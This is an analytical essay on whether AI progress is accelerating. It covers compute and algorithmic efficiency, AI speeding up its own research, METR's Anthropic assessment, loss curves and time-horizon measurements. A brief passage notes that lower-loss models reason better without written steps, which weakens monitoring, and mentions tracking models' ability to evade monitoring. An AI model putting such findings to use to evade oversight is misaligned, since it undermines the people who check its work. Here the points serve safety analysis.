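Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons for the pause. One was a shortage of chips. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 operations would have tied up around half of them for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and for serving its users. The other reason was that RL offered similar gains for a small fraction of the cost. As Ord explains, this advantage lasts only while RL is a small part of the total.

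The losses OpenAI has since published support this account. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o1 but also a lower capability score, so its extra pretraining had helped, but less than o1's RL had. A company deciding how to use its next chips had good reason to choose RL, even if the scaling laws still held.

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed its problems around March 2026 with a model codenamed Spud, and then applied two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused compute within a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also described Spud as the result of two years of research. gw presents this account as the leading explanation, not as established fact. Still, You's forecast was that no pretraining run would reach 10^27 operations before 2027, and by September 2026 Astra's total was already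 close to that. The people who saw poor returns in 2024 were right about OpenAI's next few models but wrong to conclude that larger ones had no future.

### How much comes from better algorithms

Better algorithms also increase what a training run can achieve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that is right, a training run in 2026 achieves as much as one with 216 times the compute would have with 2023 methods. Combined with fourfold annual growth in compute, effective compute would grow 24-fold a year, with algorithms contributing a little more than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

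Algorithmic progress seems to account for a larger share of the gains at Anthropic. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that it had dominated capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than five times the compute used for GPT-4 more than three years earlier. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute the Claude models used.

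These figures weaken the common argument that AI progress must slow as soon as training runs stop growing. They also weaken any forecast that predicts capability by extrapolating training compute. Conversely, xAI's Grok 4 had a larger pretraining run than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but it was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, perhaps because xAI had worse algorithms.

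But finding better algorithms also takes chips. Researchers find them by running experiments, and many ideas have to work at a fairly large scale before a developer will use them in a major training run. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If chip supply stopped growing, algorithmic progress would probably slow as well, though nobody knows by how much.

### When AI does the research

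Better algorithms also get harder to find, as Thorstad's examples from drugs, farming and chips would suggest. Until recently developers made up for this by hiring more people and buying more compute. If AI systems do the research, improving them increases the amount of research, and the outcome depends on whether that amount grows faster than the difficulty.

Economists and forecasters express this with a parameter called r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual way to estimate it:

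r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

An r of 2 means that doubling the total research done so far doubles efficiency twice.

Suppose the number of chips stays fixed, AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the research they do per month. If r is 2, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.41, for each doubling of efficiency. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but the AI systems do that research twice as fast, so it takes only 0.71 times as long. For any r, the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) / 2. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

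| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | 2nd doubling | 3rd | 4th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months | 8 days |
| 1 | 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 256 years |

If r is above 1, progress accelerates, and if r stayed at 2, there would be infinitely many doublings within about 20 months. Something would break down before then, as with Solomonoff's equations. If r is below 1, efficiency still improves, but ever more slowly. The Moore's law figures given earlier, where each doubling took about 15% more research than the last, correspond to an r of about 5, but they describe transistors, not AI software.

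An r below 1 would not refute the threshold version of the argument. In practice, unlike in this simplified case, developers keep adding chips and staff, so AI could still reach a dangerous level at an ordinary pace.

Estimates of r depend heavily on how fast the companies' research inputs grow, which nobody outside the companies knows. If efficiency grows sixfold a year (a logarithmic growth rate of 1.79), r would be about 1.3 if inputs grew fourfold a year, like Anthropic's spending on compute, and about 0.8 if they grew tenfold.

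Many algorithms are also scale-dependent, meaning they help more in larger training runs. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It might reduce the compute needed by 10% in a small run and by 75% in a run 100,000 times larger. If a developer discovers it and then scales up, much of the apparent algorithmic progress will come from the growth in compute. That part of the gain would not occur if the number of chips were fixed.

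Davidson thinks the resulting bias is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training compute grows little in that time. A hypothetical example with a longer gap of one year shows how to correct for the bias. Suppose a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and that matching the second model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26. The apparent efficiency gain is a factor of 3.3. To remove the bias, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods but only 10^25 operations. If matching that model with the 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the true gain is a factor of 2.5.

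On a logarithmic scale, that correction reduces r by about a quarter. It would hardly matter if r were 2, but it would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, so progress would fade instead of accelerating. Davidson asks companies to publish the figures that would settle the question.

A shortage of compute for experiments could matter more. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and compute for experiments are equally important, so the speed of research is proportional to the square root of their product. With a fixed number of chips, doubling the labour makes research only 1.41 times faster. For progress to accelerate, r would then have to be above 2 rather than 1. The requirement is less strict if better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, and stricter if some experiments can't go ahead without more chips, however good the researchers are.

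The same model gives a rough idea of how much AI must help researchers before overall progress doubles. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, which means speeding up labour four to nine times. Because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, she thinks the required speedup may now be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

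In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa guessed that a speed-up of only about 3.5 times would be enough. Kwa started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and argued that this implies researchers work more than twice as fast. Kwa also listed ways this could be wrong. For instance, AI may write longer code to do the same job, or people may use it for low-value programs they would not otherwise have written.

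### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The most detailed evidence comes from the investigation that prompted Cotra's essay. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if it was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

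Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

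*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On those figures, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

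Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. The public therefore has fairly good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but must largely trust METR's judgment about why.

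nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length after large-scale RL. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled, and the trend looks straight before and after that. Nobody credited OpenAI's 2024 speedup to AI research assistants, which were not good enough at the time. So perhaps Anthropic sped up later because it adopted large-scale RL later.

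This explanation fits the public data well and needs no new cause. It is also partly compatible with METR's view, since METR thinks other factors mattered more at the start. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace up since then, and METR's reasons on that point are redacted.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This curve also fits well, and it leaves less acceleration to attribute to AI assistance.

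Results from 2027 should help to separate these explanations. If AI research is speeding itself up, Anthropic's line should keep getting steeper. If RL arrived late and permanently changed the rate of progress, the line should stay straight at its new slope. RL may instead have given only a temporary boost while its compute caught up with pretraining, a possibility *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* described earlier for a different measure. Progress would then fall back to the old slope, and the long-term trend would have been brought forward by less than a year.

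OpenAI published figures in November on how its researchers use AI, and *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) argues that they count against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of coding tools had risen about 900% since July, and the amount of code per person had also risen sharply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A shortage of compute could explain this, but so could researchers running larger or better-chosen experiments, which a simple count would miss.

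## Which measure of progress should be extrapolated?

Estimates of how much AI progress has sped up range from not at all to sevenfold, and much of the difference comes from what researchers measure. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. Anthropic's capability index has risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures and found acceleration in three: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. On those three, reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast.

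The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, had risen in a straight line. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent RL has not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the rate of progress. But the other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and RL works best. The acceleration they show may not extend to other kinds of work.

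### What each scale can register

Some of these curves have to flatten eventually, whatever happens to AI.

| Measure | Limit built into the scale | What the spacing depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 100%, or less if the test contains errors | How many easy and hard questions the test has |
| Pretraining loss | The irreducible loss, which nobody knows exactly | The test text and how developers split it into tokens |
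| ECI | None | The curve that Epoch AI assumes between ability and test scores |
| Time horizon | None, but the longest task in the test is a practical limit | How long people took on each task |

The spacing of a scale affects whether progress on it looks steady. ECI assumes that a model's score on every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve as its ability rises. On that curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in ability as going from 88% to 95%. A different curve could fit the results about as well but would stretch some parts of the index and squeeze others.

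Growth in time horizons can look explosive when measured in hours and steady when measured in doublings, and nobody has shown that either is the natural unit of capability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. In hours, that increase is larger than all the progress from the first language models to Opus 4.5. It is only about 1.3 doublings, while getting from GPT-4's 4 minutes to 5 hours took more than six.

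The threshold version of the argument needs a scale on which someone can say in advance where the danger begins, and a trend that reaches that point. The scale doesn't need a natural unit. Pretraining loss is easy to measure precisely, but nobody knows beforehand what a model will be able to do at a given loss. Time horizons describe abilities that people can picture, such as doing a month's work, but they depend on many more assumptions.

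### OpenAI's falling loss

The losses OpenAI published in November 2026 fell quickly at first, stayed almost level for years apart from a dip at GPT-4.5, and then fell steeply. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and o3 scored 0.902 two years after GPT-4. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. An unreleased model has reached 0.732, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). At that loss, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 48%, up from 40% for GPT-4.

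Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. But the slower line averages two different periods. GPT-4 alone improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, more than the whole line falls between 2022 and early 2026. Over the next two years only GPT-4.5 improved much on GPT-4, by about 0.034, while o3 was 0.008 better. So the sevenfold figure partly reflects how little most of OpenAI's base models improved in between.

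Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of line. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. Starting from 0.732, the loss would reach that range in two and a half to four months on the faster line and in 17 to 28 months on the slower one. The faster line can't continue for long, because it would reach zero in less than five years and the irreducible loss is above zero.

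### Did pretraining really accelerate?

Pachocki treats the acceleration as real and thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining research could come as soon as 2027. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese account of his post, includes some evidence that AI is already helping. Researchers at OpenAI said the key insight in their pretraining work for GPT-6.2 Astra came from discussions with Codex, the company's coding agent. Another researcher's idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested changes. These recollections show that AI contributed, but not how much of the fall in loss it caused.

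gw's explanation, that two years of delayed pretraining work arrived all at once, is plausible on a rough calculation. Suppose the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.5, an invented figure, and the rest of the loss shrinks with compute at the rate in the published Chinchilla formula. Getting from 0.90 to 0.76 would then take about 16 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, as the estimates in the previous section imply, that would take ten and a half months. At the faster rate that METR measured, it takes just under eleven. On these assumptions, 2026 was an ordinary year and the plateau before it was the exception.

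The result depends heavily on the invented value for the irreducible loss, though. If that value were 0.6, the same improvement would take about 60 times as much effective compute, or more than 15 months of ordinary growth, and progress in 2026 would have been unusually fast. If gw is right, the steep fall should slow down once OpenAI has used up its backlog, so extrapolating it would be a mistake. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would show whether the 2026 models simply used more compute or achieved a lower loss than older methods would have with the same amount.

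Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The test set consists of code, and recent models train with more focus on code than older ones did, so a model could improve a lot on this test and much less on other text.

Another possible source is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information and be harder to predict. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become about 1.01 with the new tokenizer, without any change in the model. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a big improvement, and the change of tokenizer would account for part of the plateau. But a change made in 2024 can't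 explain a steep fall in 2026.

In December, Kaplan responded to OpenAI's chart by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes but not the levels, as oaoage explains. A second company's data helps rule out a fault specific to OpenAI's test set, but it does little to answer the objection about code, since Anthropic's models have also become better at programming.

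The best evidence of a real improvement comes from mathematics. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for over a year when the loss reached about 0.76, and solutions suddenly began appearing one after another in the company's Slack threads. No choice of tokenizer could produce those solutions. But OpenAI was also improving its RL at the time, so the timing doesn't prove that better pretraining was the cause.

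### Why loss and ability come apart

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet differ less, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses. Loss doesn't reflect the gains from RL, and reasoning at length before answering doesn't lower it either, according to OpenAI.

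This is also why a break in the loss curve doesn't have to appear in a capability index. The acceleration Epoch AI found in ECI coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. If RL drives progress in one period and pretraining in the next, an index that reflects both can rise fairly steadily while the loss first stalls and then falls sharply.

Another reason is that loss depends on how confident a model is as well as how often it is right. Suppose two models repeatedly predict which of two possible tokens comes next. Model A gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 nine times out of ten, and 0.4 the other time. It ranks the correct token first 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.55. Model B gives the correct token a probability of 0.95 eight times out of ten, and 0.4 the other two times. It ranks the correct token first 80% of the time, but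 its loss is lower, at 0.22.

Developers could exploit this gap between loss and capability if regulators or industry agreements limited how low a model's loss could go. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Subtler versions might be hard to detect.

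Ivanov mainly wanted to measure how much models improve when their loss stays the same. He took 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of the base model behind each one, correcting for their different tokenizers. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date.

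At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in loss. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text or other material instead of code. This is somewhat reassuring about Ord's objection, but it comes from other companies' models and doesn't test whether OpenAI's 2026 acceleration would show up on ordinary text.

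If the same holds at the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. But 19 models are a small sample, and the release date reflects everything that changed over those 18 months, including better RL, longer reasoning and perhaps more training aimed at benchmarks. Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to push developers towards RL, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic plans to track several measures instead, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

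Loss is still worth watching, partly because it is related to an ability that benchmarks can miss. According to 虎嗅网, research that OpenAI published in November found that models with lower losses are better at complex reasoning without writing out their steps. Developers monitor models partly by reading those steps, so a falling loss can be a sign that monitoring is becoming less reliable, even if benchmark scores haven't changed.

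### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have debated whether abilities appear suddenly as models improve. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which were missing in smaller models and present in larger ones. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models scored close to zero across a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities emerge like this, they are hard to predict from a smooth trend in loss.

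Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large benchmark used one of two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. If a model must get all 30 steps of a task right and gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 0.1% of the time. It completes the task 4% of the time at 90% per step, 21% at 95%, and 74% at 99%. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a sudden jump on the whole task. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

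This was a good explanation of the early results, but the jumps still matter. A proof with one false step is invalid, and an attack on a computer network that fails at the last step doesn't do the intended damage. Anyone forecasting when AI will be able to do such things has to predict success on the whole task. The smooth curve for individual steps helps only if they know how many steps the task has and how reliable the model must be at each one.

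OpenAI's experience with open mathematics problems fits this pattern. As the loss fell steadily, a sudden run of solutions began at 0.76. After OpenAI published its chart, Yudkowsky remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI expects transformative abilities in the next range, 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be, and today's tests may not cover them. Extrapolating the loss can suggest when a model will reach that range, but not whether its abilities there will be dangerous.

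### How reliable are time horizons?

Time horizons are instead based on abilities, but their accuracy depends on the human completion times used to calculate them. METR asks software engineers to attempt each task, usually about four times, and averages the times of the successful attempts. It used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that lacked enough valid attempts. METR then treats all these times as exact in its analysis.

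*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with realistic uncertainty in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

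The doubling time is more stable because an error that affects every task equally cancels out. If the human time for every task is half what it should be, every model's horizon is halved too, but horizons still double at the same rate. The error shifts the date at which AI reaches a particular horizon only slightly. If horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America reports they did on METR's original chart, a 2.3-fold error moves the date by about five months.

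An error that grows with task length would be more serious. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, who would finish them faster than a typical expert. Suppose measured horizons have grown 64-fold, or six doublings, but the times for the longest tasks are half what a typical expert would need. True horizons would then have grown 128-fold, or seven doublings, and the true doubling time would be 14% shorter than measured. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

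Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen examined a different assumption in METR's method, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve in place of this straight line. In all 12 of their tests, their version was better than the standard method at predicting results on tasks it had not been fitted to. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which is why models could pass through that range with so little improvement.

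They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, and the latest models are well past the flat stretch. The finding matters more for predicting future growth. METR's tasks take people up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond that. If week-long tasks are barely harder for AI than day-long ones, horizons will grow rapidly even if the models improve only a little. If week-long tasks are much harder, horizons will stall even as the models improve.

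Fithian and Nguyen also estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Fithian and Nguyen's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how capable models are at these tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

The test is also running out of hard tasks. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon is 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributes the width of that interval to the best models having nearly saturated the task set. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would take about 15 months to grow from the bottom of the interval to the top. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still describe the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

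Outside software, how long a task takes people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. METR found only a weak relation between the two on tasks that involve understanding videos, and another group found the same across a broad range of paid work. A time horizon for such tasks means little, even if researchers can calculate one.

### What happens inside the companies

Naam compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. To do this, he converts models' ECI scores into expected time horizons on METR's tasks. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, an influential 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, are more than 110 times as long as either company's.

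A constant 33-fold gap, or about five doublings, would only delay the forecasts by about 20 months at one doubling every four months. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* implies. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and no fixed delay will correct for it.

Four months is a short period, and the internal figures have other problems. Naam compares them with converted index scores rather than with METR's direct measurements of the same models. Staff also choose which tasks to give to AI, and may hand over harder ones as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Other data from OpenAI shows substantial growth over a longer period. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours without help, up from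 23% in March, according to 虎嗅网. That would put OpenAI's 50% horizon for its own research at very roughly two to four hours, still far below the 12 hours that METR estimated for a model from early 2026.

The gap is probably real, because METR's newer tests also suggest it. Models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of research is work of this kind, where nobody can check a decision quickly. Someone who fears that AI will take over AI research should therefore give more weight to the companies' internal records than to METR's chart. The chart is more relevant to cyberattacks, since an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked.

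## Can the data tell an exponential from an S-curve?

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but according to the saturation objection, this growth will eventually level off. Checking whether an exponential or an S-curve fits the data better is a poor test of this while capability is far below its ceiling, because the two curves are nearly identical at that stage.

### How far apart the curves are

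The most common formula for an S-curve is the logistic curve:

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the inflection point and k is the early growth rate. Long before t₀, the logistic curve f is almost identical to the exponential L × e^(k(t − t₀)). The ratio of f to this exponential is 1 − f/L, so an S-curve that has reached 10% of its ceiling is 10% below the exponential.

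The table assumes that the exponential doubles every four months. The delay is how much later the S-curve reaches a given level than the exponential does.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2 days |
| 10% | 10% | 18 days |
| 25% | 25% | 7 weeks |
| 50% (inflection point) | 50% | 4 months |
| 90% | 90% | 13 months |

A capability at a tenth of its ceiling would be only 18 days behind the exponential, even though it would reach its inflection point in about 13 months.

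Early data also can't fix the ceiling and the inflection date separately. They fix only the growth rate k and the combination L × e^(−kt₀). Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves that combination unchanged, so the early part of the curve stays the same. Suppose models have a time horizon of 1 hour today, and the early doubling time was four months:

| | Ceiling of 40 hours | Ceiling of 400 hours | No ceiling |
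|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 7.7 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Today | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| In two years | 25 hours | 55 hours | 64 hours |
| In four years | 40 hours | 365 hours | 4,096 hours |

To tell the two ceilings apart using last year's models, METR would have to measure their horizons to within a few seconds.

Real measurements are far less precise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, but the confidence interval extends down to 5.3 hours, which is 56% lower. An S-curve doesn't fall that far below its exponential until it has passed 56% of its ceiling, which is beyond its inflection point. Combining many models reduces the noise, and older models have narrower intervals, but a bend would show up first in the newest models, which are the hardest to measure.

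This is because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less. According to Cotra, only 19 tasks in the later version had estimated times above 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time and four reliably. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks are unreliable. The published intervals are also slightly too narrow, since ErnestScribbler found that they widen by 14% after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people.

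METR says it doesn't fit a logistic curve to its data because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that when only the early part of the curve is available, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

The formula does give a minimum for the ceiling. If the data rule out a shortfall of more than 25%, the ceiling must be at least four times the current level, because a lower one would already have produced a larger shortfall. But that guarantees only two more doublings. Even if growth so far looked perfectly exponential, data this accurate could not rule out that it was about to slow. Forecasting further ahead requires other evidence, such as trends in chips and algorithms.

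### The time-horizon record

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. METR predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. It also noted that the doubling time might have shortened to between three and five months in 2024, but only six models supported this.

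Later models made the speed-up clearer. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. In early 2026, METR revised its task set, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, reports a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those from 2025 alone. Doubling every three and a half months, midway between the two, means roughly tenfold growth a year.

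The post expected growth to return to its old pace in 2026 or 2027, once the easy gains from scaling up RL ran out. That had not happened by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. This agrees well with the earlier estimate for Opus 4.6. If a 12-hour horizon in February doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 46 hours in September, when OpenAI released Astra.

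The same update included the weak results on judgment tasks. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models did badly on open-ended tasks. So the 3.6-month doubling time applies to tasks with clear criteria for success, and nobody has shown that other work follows the same curve.

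The most recent 50% horizons are also open to doubt. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the 50% and 80% horizons had previously risen together, but that the 80% horizon had since grown more slowly. It rose quickly when developers scaled up RL, but after o3 it seemed to return to its earlier slope, and Opus 4.6 was roughly on that line. One commenter thought that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% figures, and another noted that some METR staff suspected the same.

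Fithian and Nguyen point out that METR estimates a model's horizon without using its release date, so METR could have found any trend over time rather than only an exponential. They also find that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, which might explain some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024, when models' horizons passed through that range. It can't explain growth since o3, whose horizon was already 1 hour 32 minutes in April 2025.

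### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Someone who compares doubling times from enough starting dates will find one that makes growth look faster. Epoch AI's April 2026 test reduces this problem. For each of its four measures, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted results over the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. A curve that merely fits the noise in old data tends to predict later results badly.

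On the three measures that had accelerated, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. On WeirdML, the best predictor was a single straight line. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on that measure means exponential growth in hours. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with four ways of selecting models, such as using only those that set a new record, and reached the same broad conclusions.

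Several accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well as the pair of straight lines did, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters a great deal for long forecasts, because two straight lines imply that progress is now steady at a faster rate, while most of the other candidates imply that it keeps getting faster. One of them, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a particular date.

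None of the eight curves levels off, so the test did not compare an exponential with an S-curve. Two of them allow the slope to change and could have shown a slowdown, but the other six only allow progress to stay steady or speed up. The steady rise on WeirdML is not evidence of a plateau.

### The Wharton S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) compares the two curves using METR's time horizons for 15 models that were the most capable of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The best-fitting S-curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. METR had also fitted an S-curve to its earlier data, but that curve's inflection point was far in the future.

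Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation for a plateau. In their model, a system's time horizon is the product of two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part covers pretraining and any later training that does not teach reasoning. The reasoning part covers training a model to think at length before answering, and is zero for models without that training. Each part follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants. The fit puts the inflection points at 21 November 2024 for the base part and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning part. On this account, improvement in base models slowed because further scaling had become too expensive, and reasoning then kept the total growing for a while.

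The comparison of the curves used mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and measured horizons. This error is in squared minutes, so its square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
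| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

A theorem in the paper describes what happens when several technologies multiply together. It assumes k identical S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially at k times the rate of a single curve, to within a factor of five. Each time one of the technologies flattens, the growth rate of the product falls. After the last inflection point, the product is between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. With three technologies that each grow at 20% a year, for example, the total would grow at about 60% a year at first, then 40%, then 20%, and then stop. (These are continuous rates, which add when the technologies multiply.)

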